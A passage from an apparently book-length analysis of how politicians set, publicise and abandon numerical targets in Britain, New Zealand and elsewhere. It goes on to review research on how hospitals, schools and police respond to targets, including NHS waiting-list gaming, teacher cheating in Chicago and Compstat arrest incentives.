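So far, neglect has damaged American statistics more visibly than falsification has. Mutikani reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lost many experienced staff in the federal layoffs and resignations of 2025, and that more than a third of its senior posts were estimated to be vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau collected fewer prices for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During a 43-day government shutdown, it could not collect data for the October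 2025 unemployment rate, the first such gap in its history. Trump is only partly responsible, since administrations of both parties had underfunded the bureau for years.

The independence of the Bureau of Labor Statistics is still under threat. The administration wants to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, most of them career staff who work on policy. If that included statisticians, a future president could dismiss the people who calculate a figure as well as the person who announces it. McEntarfer's dismissal may already have made some statisticians more nervous about publishing bad news, though their published figures show no sign of it.

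Attacking the figures also makes them less useful to the leader later. A president who has persuaded supporters that the jobs numbers are fake will find it harder to take credit when unemployment falls.

### Choosing which results to mention

Leaders can benefit from a figure without changing it by choosing when to talk about it. Research on local politicians finds that they speak more about crime when it falls and about wages when they rise. Suppose a city publishes ten indicators and the mayor mentions only the five that improved. Residents who rely on the mayor for this information may think everything is improving.

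A mayor's citing of wage or crime figures is weak evidence that those figures influence policy. Talk about wages is a little more revealing than talk about crime, because a city government has only limited influence over wages. A mayor who mentions wages mainly in good years is probably claiming credit for something that would have happened anyway.

### Whether leaders care about outcomes or appearances

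When a government hires police officers or cuts taxes in an election year, voters get more policing or more money, even though the timing can look cynical. A biased forecast or a misclassified subsidy gives them nothing, and it may do harm if households and firms act on false information or if debts build up unnoticed.

The conditions in which leaders do these things are better evidence of their motives than the acts themselves. A leader who cared only about outcomes would have no reason to publish rosier forecasts when eligible for re-election, or to use more accounting devices where outsiders can't see them. Both patterns suggest that leaders care about appearances, but do not prove that they are indifferent to outcomes. A leader who wants to reduce unemployment must stay in office to do it, and may consider a flattering forecast a small compromise.

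Leaders do not always want the flattering number. PBS News' *Trump keeps heralding an economic boom* (2026) reported in September that a surprisingly good jobs report had frustrated the president. This may be because a strong labour market gives the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, less reason to cut interest rates. When a leader has several goals, a better figure for one can get in the way of another, whereas a leader optimizing only the jobs count would not have minded.

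Experience with the European deficit rules suggests that leaders who can't fake a figure won't necessarily improve the outcome. As Alt and colleagues point out, a government about to exceed the limit could cut spending or raise taxes, disguise the deficit, or break the rule openly. Governments with transparent, well-audited budgets mostly reported their deficits honestly, but some of them still went over the limit.

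## How politicians set, publicize and drop numerical targets

European governments wrote the 3% deficit limit into a treaty, so a finance minister could not simply withdraw it. Most targets are much easier to drop. A prime minister announces a number and a date, officials report progress for a few years, and the government then meets the target, misses it, redefines it or stops mentioning it. How the government handles the target is evidence of how much it cares about the indicator.

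### Steering officials and reassuring voters

The political scientist Christina Boswell argues in *Manufacturing Political Trust* (2018) that ministers use targets both to steer officials, by telling them what to achieve and checking whether they have, and to signal to voters that the government is committed to something and willing to be judged on it. James and colleagues similarly argue that governments publish performance figures in general partly in the hope that accountability will create trust.

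Targets for managing public services call for different numbers from targets for appealing to voters. To steer a police force, a minister might ask it to cut repeat burglaries on certain estates by 8% and adjust the figure as circumstances change, but few voters would notice. "Halve burglary" is a better slogan, but it may be unachievable, and the minister can't adjust a famous promise without appearing to back down. Boswell, who studied British asylum, immigration and defence policy, thinks governments often use one target for both purposes and create problems for each.

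If leaders set targets mainly to send a signal to voters, we would expect them to choose round numbers on subjects voters worry about, even where they have little control, and to drop the targets when they become embarrassing. If leaders set targets mainly to steer government, we would expect officials to monitor progress closely, budgets to reflect the target, and the target to stay in use after press coverage fades.

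### Blair's targets and their abolition

From 1998 the British Treasury gave departments multi-year budgets in return for *public service agreements*, published lists of what the money should achieve. The first round contained several hundred targets. By 2007 the government had cut the system to 30 agreements, probably because a department with dozens of priorities can ignore most of them.

In 2001 Tony Blair set up a Delivery Unit of a few dozen people under Michael Barber, a former education adviser, to pursue a short list of priorities in health, education, crime and transport. For each priority, the department plotted where the figure should be at each point before the deadline. The unit compared new data with this trajectory, rated the chance of success with traffic-light colours and reported to Blair, who met the responsible ministers regularly. Voters saw very little of this, so a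 wish to impress them can't explain it. Some of Blair's own advisers criticised the approach. One of them, Geoff Mulgan, objected that "Policies aren't the same as parcels", as quoted in Progress' *From Instruction to Innovation*.

Other targets began as public promises. In a television interview in February 2003, Blair said he wanted asylum applications halved by September. The government met the target, helped by measures it had already taken, such as new visa requirements and the closure of a migrant camp near Calais.

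Missing a target could damage a minister. Estelle Morris had promised to resign if 11-year-olds' results in English and mathematics fell short of the 2002 targets. They did, and she resigned as education secretary that October, although a row over exam grading had also weakened her.

The Conservatives had campaigned against central targets, and the coalition they formed with the Liberal Democrats in May 2010 abolished the agreements within weeks and closed the Delivery Unit later that year. Departments then published plans that mostly listed actions and dates, such as introducing a bill by November. Ministers also stopped managing hospitals against the 18-week limit on waits for treatment, but introduced a new version in 2012, after long waits had increased. It required 92% of patients on the waiting list to have waited less than 18 weeks.

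The child poverty targets took longer to remove. The government missed its target of halving child poverty by 2010, but Labour had put further targets into law just before losing office, so the Conservatives needed a new act of Parliament to abolish them. The act they passed in 2016 replaced the targets with a duty to report on children in workless households and on school attainment, which also changed how the government defined the problem.

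### Net migration and Sunak's five pledges

The coalition kept some numerical targets. In January 2010 David Cameron had said he wanted net migration, the number of people moving to Britain minus the number leaving, to be in the "tens of thousands". The phrase was easy to remember, and the limit it implied, 100,000, was a round number well below the level at the time.

Net migration was a poor target because ministers couldn't control how many people left and, under European Union rules, couldn't limit most arrivals from other member states. The figure also came largely from interviews with a sample of travellers at ports and airports. The Home Office still took the target seriously. It capped visas for skilled workers, set a minimum income for people bringing in a foreign spouse and ended a scheme that let foreign graduates stay to work. Other departments wanted students left out of the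 count because universities depended on their fees, but Theresa May refused, first as home secretary and then as prime minister. This is probably the clearest British case of ministers sacrificing other goals for a national indicator.

The government never met the target. In 2017 George Osborne, who had been Cameron's chancellor, wrote that none of the cabinet's senior members supported it in private. Yet the party repeated it in three manifestos, presumably because withdrawing it would have looked like a decision to accept more immigration. Boris Johnson dropped it in 2019, and net migration later passed 900,000 a year.

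Rishi Sunak made five pledges in January 2023 and asked voters to judge him on them. He promised to halve inflation that year, grow the economy, get debt falling, cut National Health Service (NHS) waiting lists and pass new laws to stop small boats bringing migrants across the Channel. Forecasters already expected inflation to fall by more than half, and the Bank of England had more control over it than Sunak did. His slogan "Stop the boats" implied that the crossings would end, although he had pledged only to pass laws.

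| British target | Set by | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve asylum applications by September 2003 | Blair | Met | The government claimed success |
| 18-week limit on hospital waits by the end of 2008 | Blair's government | Met | Coalition relaxed it in 2010 and redefined it in 2012 |
| Halve child poverty by 2010 | Blair's government | Missed | Conservatives abolished the later legal targets in 2016 |
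| Net migration in the tens of thousands | Cameron | Never met | Johnson dropped it in 2019 |
| Halve inflation in 2023 | Sunak | Met | Sunak claimed credit |
| Economic growth | Sunak | Barely any growth in 2023 | Sunak pointed to better growth in 2024 |
| Falling debt | Sunak | Debt still rising as a share of GDP | Sunak pointed to forecasts of a later fall |
| Shorter NHS waiting lists | Sunak | Missed | Sunak admitted failure and partly blamed strikes |
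| New laws to stop small boats | Sunak | Law passed, but boats kept coming | Sunak lost office in 2024 |

### Starmer's milestones

Keir Starmer became prime minister in July 2024 with five broad "missions". In December he added six milestones and promised to reach them by spring 2029, with the next general election due that year at the latest (LabourList, *What is Keir Starmer's Plan for Change*, 2024). Asked what the milestones were for, Starmer gave both of Boswell's reasons. He said they would let voters measure progress and hold the government to account, and would "push and drive the reform we need" (LabourList, 2024). A LabourList commentary (2024) said that politicians must choose between achievable targets that prove progress and harder ones that push people to make it, and judged the milestones to be "a bit of both".

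Several of the numbers were old. The NHS milestone was the 92% standard from 2012, which hospitals had not met for years. The target of 1.5 million homes in five years works out to 300,000 a year, which had also been the Conservatives' aim.

Starmer refused to set a numerical target for migration, the issue that had caused the Conservatives the most trouble. The BBC's *Six takeaways from Keir Starmer's 'plan for change'* reported that when journalists pressed him for one, he declined to put an "arbitrary number" on it. The *Government Tracker* run by Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, rates Labour's vaguer promise to reduce net migration as on track.

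Other promises changed as they became milestones. Labour's manifesto promised zero-carbon electricity by 2030, while the milestone was at least 95% clean power. The manifesto also promised to "secure" the highest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich democracies, but the new plan said only that the government would "aim to deliver" it. The government denied weakening the growth pledge. It never defined "sustained", and Full Fact got no reply when it asked for a definition in August 2025 (*Is the government on course to secure ‘the highest sustained growth’*, 2026).

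The minister first suggested that the housing pledge meant homes started, according to Full Fact's *Is the government on track to deliver 1.5 million new homes?* (2024). The government then said it meant net additional homes, a count that includes conversions and subtracts demolitions.

| Milestone or pledge | Latest result | Full Fact's rating, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% of NHS waits under 18 weeks by March 2029 | 65.8% in June 2026 | In progress |
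| 1.5 million more homes in England | 208,600 in 2024/25 | Appears off track |
| Decisions on 150 major infrastructure projects | Not yet due | In progress |
| Higher living standards in every part of the UK | Not yet due | Appears on track |
| 13,000 more neighbourhood police | Not yet due | Appears on track |
| 75% of five-year-olds ready for school | Not yet due | Wait and see |
| At least 95% clean power by 2030 | Not yet due | Not among the pledges rated |
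| Highest sustained growth in the G7 | Joint highest per head in one of eight quarters | Appears off track |

The NHS milestone has had the clearest effect on what the government does. NHS England set an interim target of 65% for March 2026 and met it after a sudden improvement that month. Full Fact's *Is the government on course to meet the NHS 18-week standard* (2026) cites reports that £120 million of "sprint funding" had helped. The Health Foundation, a research charity, found that the NHS missed its four other key targets for planned care that month. Those targets may have been harder to meet, but the multitask model would also predict this pattern if managers concentrated on the number ministers talked about most. The next interim target, 70% by March 2027, still leaves 22 percentage points to gain in the following two years.

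The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that ministers might meet the headline targets at the expense of the missions behind them. The 18-week target could keep attention on hospitals when the government wanted to move care into the community. The school-readiness target could widen inequality if programmes concentrated on children who were nearly ready and neglected those furthest behind.

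In July 2025, according to Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether the milestones would be dropped like Labour's "three foundations", "six first steps", "five missions" and "seven pillars of growth". The government had not yet published the dashboard it had promised for tracking the milestones. Civil Service World's *From missions to milestones* describes how, by autumn, the government had reduced the six milestones to three priorities (living standards, the NHS and secure borders) and moved its delivery unit into the prime minister's office. Around the same time, the Institute for Government reported that politicians and officials saw visible progress towards the milestones as the priority before the next election. Officials could keep working towards the numbers even if ministers stopped using the list as a slogan.

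### What Burnham has kept

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on July 20, 2026, without a general election, and said he would work to the 2024 manifesto. That commits him to its pledges on homes and NHS waits, but not necessarily to the milestones announced after the election. In August, a House of Lords Library briefing found it unclear how far he would keep Starmer's objectives. Burnham promised a ten-year plan of his own, and PoliticsHome's *PM Confirms His Ten-Year Plan Will Be Published Before Christmas* (2026) reported in November that it was still on schedule. *Andy Burnham’s 10-year plan* (Gopal, 2026) describes his critics' concern that it will be less transformational than he promised.

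Burnham has dropped Starmer's plan to make digital identity mandatory for checking people's right to work. He also wants regional mayors to report on fewer targets, as part of a wider transfer of power from London.

He soon set a demanding goal himself. In his first speech as prime minister, he said his first instruction would be "to end rough sleeping in our country". Four weeks later, the government announced £442 million to give "everyone who needs it a route off the streets by Christmas". The money suggests commitment, but offering everyone a route off the streets is easier than ending rough sleeping, because some people may not take it. The government could therefore claim success even if the count of rough sleepers is well above zero.

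Full Fact has rated 95 Labour government pledges and counts 24 as achieved. Nearly all of those 24 are things a government can do directly, such as passing a law, setting up a body or ordering a review. The two numerical pledges among them, two million extra NHS appointments a year and 8,500 more mental health staff, measure activity rather than whether patients got better. A government that wants a good score therefore has reason to promise actions instead of outcomes.

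### New Zealand's two target programmes

New Zealand has twice made a small set of targets central to government. In 2012 John Key's centre-right National government chose ten results to achieve by 2017, including less crime, fewer repeat offenders, higher school attainment and more immunized children. It made groups of department heads jointly responsible for each result, because problems such as reoffending are affected by several agencies. It also published progress every six months. Rodney Scott and Ross Boyd studied the programme and reported improvement in all ten areas, though the government missed some of the targets. Reoffending, for example, fell at first and then slowly rose again. It is unclear how much would have improved without the programme, because there was no comparable country without one to measure against.

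A Labour-led coalition took office in late 2017 and dropped the programme within months. National returned to power under Christopher Luxon and announced nine new targets in April 2024, most of them for 2030. According to Inside Government, Luxon said the government had "reinstated" targets to focus the public sector and had made them "deliberately ambitious".

Politicians and officials can differ over which targets to set. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that officials told ministers the violent crime target would be hard to achieve and suggested an easier replacement. Ministers kept the original target, and the figure fell below it years early.

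That success is less certain than it looks. The target was 20,000 fewer victims of assault, robbery or sexual assault. The first quarterly report found almost 30,000 more victims, and a later one found 33,662 fewer than the quarter before. The figure comes from a household survey, and sampling error probably explains part of a change that exceeds the whole target in a few months.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) publishes a rating for each target every quarter. One target was to cut the number of people on Jobseeker Support, the main unemployment benefit, from 190,000 to 140,000. Papers that DPMC (2025) released in response to an information request include a central assessment of the plan for meeting this target. DPMC's *Fewer people on the Jobseeker Support benefit* (2024) rated the target "Feasible" when 196,400 people were on the benefit. By June 2026 the number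 had risen to 218,500, and DPMC's *Fewer people on the Jobseeker Support benefit* (2026) rated the target "At Risk".

| Target | Latest reported result | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% through emergency departments within six hours | 76.3% | Improving slowly |
| 95% treated within four months | 72.6% | Could be met |
| Fewer than 900 serious, persistent young offenders | 892 in late 2025 | Met early |
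| 20,000 fewer victims of violent crime | About 37,000 fewer | Met early |
| 140,000 people on Jobseeker Support | 218,500 | Likely to be missed |
| 80% of pupils present for more than 90% of term | Still short | Could be met |
| 80% of Year 8 pupils at the expected level | Far short | Likely to be missed |
| Fewer than 800 households in emergency housing | Below 800 | Met early |
| Net emissions within limits for 2022–2025 and 2026–2030 | Within limits | On track |

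The young offender figure comes from RNZ's *How many of the government's 9 key targets has it achieved?*, and Hancock reports the early success on emergency housing in *Four govt targets still at risk of not being met*. But the government also tightened the rules on who could get emergency housing, and charities said some of the people it turned away had nowhere else to go. The target counted households in emergency housing, so refusing a family would improve the figure as much as finding them a home.

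Supporters and opponents of the government described the same results differently before the election of November 2026. *Measuring progress* (Farrar, 2026), a blog sympathetic to National, counted six of the nine targets as "basically looking good". NZ Labour's *Luxon continues to fail New Zealanders* (2026) said National was set to miss its Jobseeker target by almost 80,000. That figure was roughly the gap to the target in June 2026, four years before the deadline. In June, NZ Labour's *National refuses to own failed Jobseeker target* (2026) had cited government forecasts that the target would be missed by more than 60,000.

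The government preferred to talk about whether results were improving. New Zealand Government's *Health targets* (2026) announced that all five of its health targets, two of which are among the nine, had improved for two years in a row. The share of emergency patients dealt with within six hours rose by 2.4 percentage points in a year, but it needs to rise by about 4.7 points a year to reach 95% by mid-2030. The share of patients treated within four months rose by 8.7 points, more than the 5.6 points a year needed to reach its target. The press release also attributed an earlier decline to Labour's removal of health targets. The pandemic disrupted hospitals in the same period, so the timing alone is weak evidence that removing the targets caused the decline.

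Luxon's coalition lost its majority, Reuters reported on November 27 (*New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). He remained caretaker prime minister while negotiating with the centrist Opportunity party. Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year (*Kingmaker or spoiler?*). The future of the nine targets will depend on those talks.

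### How well Boswell's account fits

Most of these targets influenced policy, including those that began as slogans. Ministers changed visa rules to reduce net migration and directed money to hospitals to meet the 18-week target. Boswell's claim that one number works badly when it is used both to guide policy and to communicate with the public explains these cases better than a theory that treats targets purely as public relations. Net migration is the best example, because its simplicity made it a good slogan but hid the fact that ministers controlled only part of it.

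New Zealand's Jobseeker target fits less well with the idea that leaders drop or redefine embarrassing targets before an election. DPMC (2025) and DPMC (2026) describe the target in the same words, and officials kept publishing the bad figures. Regular public reports may make it harder to abandon a target quietly. Luxon may also have judged that dropping the target would lose him more votes than missing it.

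Changes of government ended more of these programmes than missed targets did. The coalition scrapped Blair's agreements and New Zealand Labour scrapped the ten results, although many of the figures in both programmes had improved. These decisions are easier to explain if the public associates a set of targets with the party that chose it. A minister who cared only about directing officials' work would have kept the targets that seemed to work, as the coalition eventually did with the 18-week limit. But new governments also have different priorities, and some ministers sincerely believed that central targets did harm. These examples are also among the best-known targets in two countries. Officials may have worked towards thousands of obscure targets for years without anyone using them as a signal to the public.

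### Rankings that outsiders publish

Some governments work hard to improve their place in international rankings, even though they do not choose the indicators. From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports compared countries' business regulations, using measures such as the number of days needed to register a company. The Bank soon combined these measures into a single ranking. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that governments made more of the reforms the index rewarded once the Bank ranked them publicly. Dozens of countries, by no means all of them democracies, set up committees to improve their scores.

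Narendra Modi's government aimed to bring India into the top 50 of the World Bank's Doing Business index, and India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 one. Some of that rise came from changes in the Bank's method. When Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the rankings with a consistent method, much of India's early improvement disappeared. In India, the index also covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform could raise the country's rank without reaching most businesses.

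Another weakness was that the measures mostly described what the rules required of a standard firm. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared them with surveys of actual firms and found that the official time for a permit had little relation to the time firms said they had waited. A government could therefore improve its rank by rewriting a regulation that officials rarely applied as written.

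Governments could also pressure the people who compiled the index. In 2021 an outside investigation found that World Bank staff had improperly altered data for China, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan, among others. The changes to China's data came after the Chinese government had complained about its rank, and while the Bank was seeking China's support for a funding increase. The Bank then stopped publishing the reports.

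Countries have reacted more unevenly to school tests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has tested 15-year-olds in many countries since 2000 through its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA). Germany came 21st of 31 countries in reading in the first round, and German newspapers treated the result as a national disgrace. German governments responded with common standards for schools, regular testing and €4 billion for all-day schooling. American pupils also had middling results, but few American politicians reacted. Kerstin Martens and Dennis Niemann, who compared the two countries, attribute the difference largely to expectations. Germans had believed their schools were among the best in the world, while Americans had been reading about failing schools since the 1980s.

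Politicians can also use a ranking to justify reforms they already wanted. After 2010, ministers in England cited a steep fall in Britain's PISA results since 2000 to argue for school reforms. The education researcher John Jerrim showed that too few British schools had taken part in the early rounds for a reliable comparison, and in 2012 the UK Statistics Authority criticized the government's use of the figures.

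After poor PISA results in 2010, ministers in Wales, which runs its own schools, set a target of ranking in the top 20 by the 2015 tests. In 2014, with that goal plainly out of reach, they replaced it with a target score of 500 in the 2021 tests. The pandemic delayed those tests by a year, and Welsh pupils then scored 466 in reading and mathematics and 473 in science. All three scores were lower than those from before the first target.

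## What hospitals, schools and police do under targets

Most public targets depend on people other than the politicians who set them. Ministers in Wales set a target for PISA scores but relied on teachers, who alone could change what pupils knew. A prime minister who promises shorter hospital waits depends on doctors, managers and clerks, who may treat people faster, neglect patients outside the target, or alter the records. Researchers have found ways to distinguish these responses in hospitals, schools and police forces.

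### Waiting times in England and Scotland

From 2001, no patient in England was supposed to wait more than 18 months for planned hospital treatment, and the NHS lowered the limit in stages to six months by 2005. It published each hospital's waiting times and used them in a yearly rating from zero to three stars. Managers could lose their jobs if their hospital did badly, and gained more freedom from central control if it did well. Scotland, which took charge of its own health service in 1999, kept a 12-month limit but did not publish each hospital's figures or tie managers' careers to them.

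Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England and Scotland using *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in one place from the change in another. For example, if the share of patients waiting more than six months fell from 30% to 20% in England and from 22% to 18% in Scotland, the estimated effect of the English policy would be a reduction of 6 percentage points (10 minus 4). This estimate is correct only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without that policy.

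They found that the English regime cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20% and the number waiting more than a year by nearly 60%. The size of the effect differed between published and unpublished figures, but English waits fell relative to Scottish ones in both. They also tried to allow for the possibility that health spending rose faster in England. Since Scotland had a waiting limit too, the study mainly tests the effect of the sanctions, monitoring and publicity behind the English targets.

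Hospitals might have cut waits by giving patients worse care. A follow-up paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found no apparent decline in other aspects of care. Its quality measures included death rates and readmissions, according to the Office of Health Economics (2016). Those are important, but many kinds of neglect would not affect them.

### Gaming in the English health service

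Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected evidence of such neglect in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, a harm that a study of death rates could not have detected.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some recorded many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the time limit for emergency treatment didn't start until they came in. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists,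 affecting nearly 6,000 patients.

Bevan and Hood also compared official figures with a survey of patients. Hospitals reported that about 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients said they had. The 19-point gap is hard to explain by memory alone, although patients may misjudge how long they waited, especially when they are in pain.

Bevan and Hood accepted that reported waiting times had fallen dramatically, but objected that nobody could say how much of the improvement was real, because the government rarely checked the figures and had little reason to look for evidence that would undermine its reported success.

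### The four-hour target in emergency departments

Some of the improvement was probably real and seems to have saved lives. From 2004 English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target the government lowered to 95% in 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes the pressure on staff. In 2011/12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient. Hospitals bought software to track patients, and a medical student said that a patient's name lit up after three hours.

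The recorded times show a very large spike at four hours. To estimate the distribution without the target, Gruber and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to patients who left within 3 hours or after 6 hours and 40 minutes, then extended it across the range between. By comparing the recorded times with this curve, they estimated that the target shortened stays in that range by an average of 21 minutes, and by an average of 59 minutes for patients whose stays it cut from over four hours to under four.

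The effect on deaths is harder to study, because staff might have hurried the healthiest patients through. Suppose 100 patients would have left just before four hours anyway, with a 3% risk of dying within 30 days, and staff speed up 50 others who have a 6% risk. If faster treatment made no difference, the combined group would have a death rate of 4%. If the actual rate is 3.5%, faster treatment probably prevented some deaths.

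This calculation assumes that the patients whose visits staff shortened were as ill as those who still stayed more than four hours. Gruber and colleagues found that the two groups were similar in age and predicted risk of death. The patients who left sooner had slightly worse medical histories, so the estimate may understate the benefit.

They concluded that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among the patients it affected. That would mean about 17,800 more people survived at least 30 days in 2012/13, or roughly 100 per emergency department. The reduction in deaths within a year was only about 3%, mainly because many more patients die within a year than within 30 days, so the deaths prevented are a smaller share.

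The pattern of deaths suggests that faster treatment explains the reduction. Deaths fell most for conditions in which prompt treatment matters, such as strokes and blood poisoning, while cancer deaths did not clearly change. Patients with more serious conditions had larger reductions in both waits and deaths, but were no more likely than others to have an extra hospital admission. Recording earlier times without treating patients sooner would not have changed their risk of dying.

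Staff also admitted about 12% more of the affected patients to a ward, but these patients got little or no extra treatment there, so many of the admissions were probably just a way to meet the target. The government's payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. Gruber and colleagues estimate that each extra year of life cost about $43,000, close to the most that British health authorities usually consider worth paying. The estimate assumes each patient saved lived only one more year, so the true cost could be lower.

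The method measures only the effect of the pressure as a wait nears four hours, in hospitals that had already reorganized and bought tracking software. Nobody can measure the effect of the whole policy, because there are no systematic records of waits from before the target.

### Taking people off the waiting list

A hospital can also meet a waiting target by removing people from the list. This is often legitimate, because lists contain duplicate entries, people who have died and people who have paid for private treatment. The NHS calls checking for such cases *validation*. During 2025 it paid hospitals £33 for each patient record they closed above an agreed baseline. It paid £32.5 million for validation in 2025–26.

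The official figures do not show how many people hospitals removed through validation. Analysts can only work out how many entries left the list without a reported reason, using a formula in NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026):

unreported removals = list at start + new entries − reported completions − list at end

*Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (Watson and Fisher, 2025) reports that hospitals completed 86 cases for every 100 new ones in May 2025, yet the list was getting shorter. At that rate, a list of 1,000 entries that gained 100 in a month should grow to 1,014. If it actually had 999, 15 entries must have been removed without being reported. Over the previous two financial years, about 245,000 entries a month had disappeared from the waiting list without a reported completion.

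The dispute sharpened when the NHS met its interim target for March 2026. Unreported removals rose from 14.7% of all removals in February to 17.1% in March, according to Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients*. Experts quoted in *Elective target hit after spike in ‘unreported removals’*, from the health service trade magazine HSJ, said the increase accounted for most of March's improvement. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, summarizes the magazine's finding that 21 hospital trusts made all of their improvement for the year in March, after their performance had fallen over the previous ten months.

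NHS England points out that unreported removals are not new. They averaged 17% of removals before the pandemic and 14% from 2021. In 2025 at least 73% of them involved some hospital care, compared with at least 87% of reported completions. The health department said hospitals were completing 55,000 more cases a month, while validation removals had risen by only 13,500 (Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists*). But ministers have told Parliament that they hold no central count of people removed through validation, according to answers compiled by the Conservative health spokesman, Stuart Andrew. So the 13,500 presumably covers unreported removals of every kind.

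NHS England's figures make it unlikely that hospitals invented most of the improvement. They don't show whether the payments encouraged hospitals to remove people who still needed treatment, since someone who has seen a consultant once may still need an operation. The most useful missing figure is how many people hospitals later had to put back on the waiting list. The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in March 2026 that the statistics met its standards, but that NHS England should make unreported removals easier to understand.

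Hospitals did treat more people. NHS England's *“Huge moment” as the health service hits 18-week target* (2026) reported that 506,000 more people had started treatment or completed their care than the year before. But waits that attracted less attention got worse. The King's Fund, a health think tank, found that the list for diagnostic tests had grown by 13% since July 2024 and the list for community care by 6%. Waits of more than 12 hours for a bed in emergency departments had risen by more than a quarter.

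The main list also started to grow again, from 7.11 million in March to 7.37 million by August, according to Turner (2026) in *Frankie Swords warns as Nhs Waiting List England Data hits 7.37 million*. The Nuffield Trust had warned of this kind of pattern before the deadline in *Short bursts of improvement on NHS waiting list*, where it argued that the NHS relied on short "sprints" because it had spread its money too thinly to make steady progress.

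### Cheating and coaching in American schools

In 1996 Chicago began to put schools with very low test scores on probation and to hold back pupils who failed tests at the end of certain grades. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers who responded by changing their pupils' answers. One sign was a jump in a class's scores in one year, followed by a fall the next, when the pupils had a different teacher. Another was a block of identical answers from many pupils in a class, especially if weak pupils missed easy questions but then answered hard ones correctly.

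They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common in low-scoring classes after the stakes rose. The estimate is a minimum because the method can't detect a teacher who alters answers carefully or gives pupils extra time.

In 2002 the school district let Jacob and Levitt test their method by giving about 120 classes a second exam a few weeks after the first, under closer supervision. Scores fell by about a grade level or more in the classes they suspected of cheating, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains. The retest therefore exposed cheats and cleared successful teachers, two groups that an investigation based only on unusual gains could not have told apart.

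Cheating on this scale could explain only a small part of a city-wide improvement. If cheating raises scores in one class in twenty by a whole grade level, the city's average rises by a twentieth of a grade level. But cheating can be much more common. In 2011 state investigators found it in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined.

Teachers can also raise the figure honestly by concentrating on the pupils who affect it most. The No Child Left Behind Act counted only pupils who reached a pass mark, so a school got credit for raising a pupil from 1 point below the mark to 1 above, but none for raising one from 20 below to 5 below. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, compared Chicago fifth-graders in 2002, soon after the act passed, with those who had taken the same test a year earlier, when less depended on it. Pupils in the middle of the range scored higher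 in 2002. Those in roughly the bottom fifth did not, and the results for the strongest pupils were mixed.

Scores on the official test could rise because of coaching, so Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) used a separate national test that had no consequences for schools. They compared states where the No Child Left Behind Act introduced school accountability with states that already had a similar system. By 2007 the act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They found some gains in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among weaker pupils, but no clear gain in reading in either grade.

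The national gains among weaker pupils contrast with the results from Chicago, possibly because Chicago's weakest pupils were so far below the pass mark that teachers saw little chance of getting them to pass. In a state with an easier test, or a school with fewer struggling pupils, the same rule could have led teachers to give more attention to children near the bottom.

The best evidence on whether such gains last comes from Texas, whose school ratings in the 1990s were a model for the federal act. David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed pupils to the age of 25. The ratings helped pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating, who did better in mathematics, were later more likely to finish university, and earned slightly more. But where a school had a chance of a higher rating, staff were more likely to classify low-scoring pupils as having special needs, which exempted them from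 the test. Those pupils later had less education and lower earnings.

### Minor arrests and "unfounded" rapes

Police managers adopted targets of their own in the 1990s. In 1994 the New York police started *Compstat*, regular meetings at which senior officers questioned local commanders about the latest crime figures for their areas. Most large American forces later copied it. In *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, Eckhouse (2020) studied how it changed officers' behavior.

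In her model, a careful investigation can fail, and a failed investigation looks much like doing nothing. An officer can idle, work on a long investigation or make easy arrests for minor offences, which always produce results. Suppose an officer values these choices at 11, 10 and 8 respectively, and half of investigations fail. A supervisor sometimes checks for results and punishes any officer who has none. The table shows the value of each choice to the officer as the expected penalty (the chance of a check multiplied by the punishment) increases.

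| Expected penalty | Idling | Long investigation | Minor arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

With no checks, the officer idles. Moderate checks make the investigation the officer's best choice, but strict ones lead the officer to make minor arrests, even though both the officer and the supervisor would prefer a successful investigation. An officer who liked investigating less would go straight from idling to minor arrests as checks tightened. This model assumes only that good work sometimes produces no visible result, whereas the multitask model requires a second duty that goes unmeasured.

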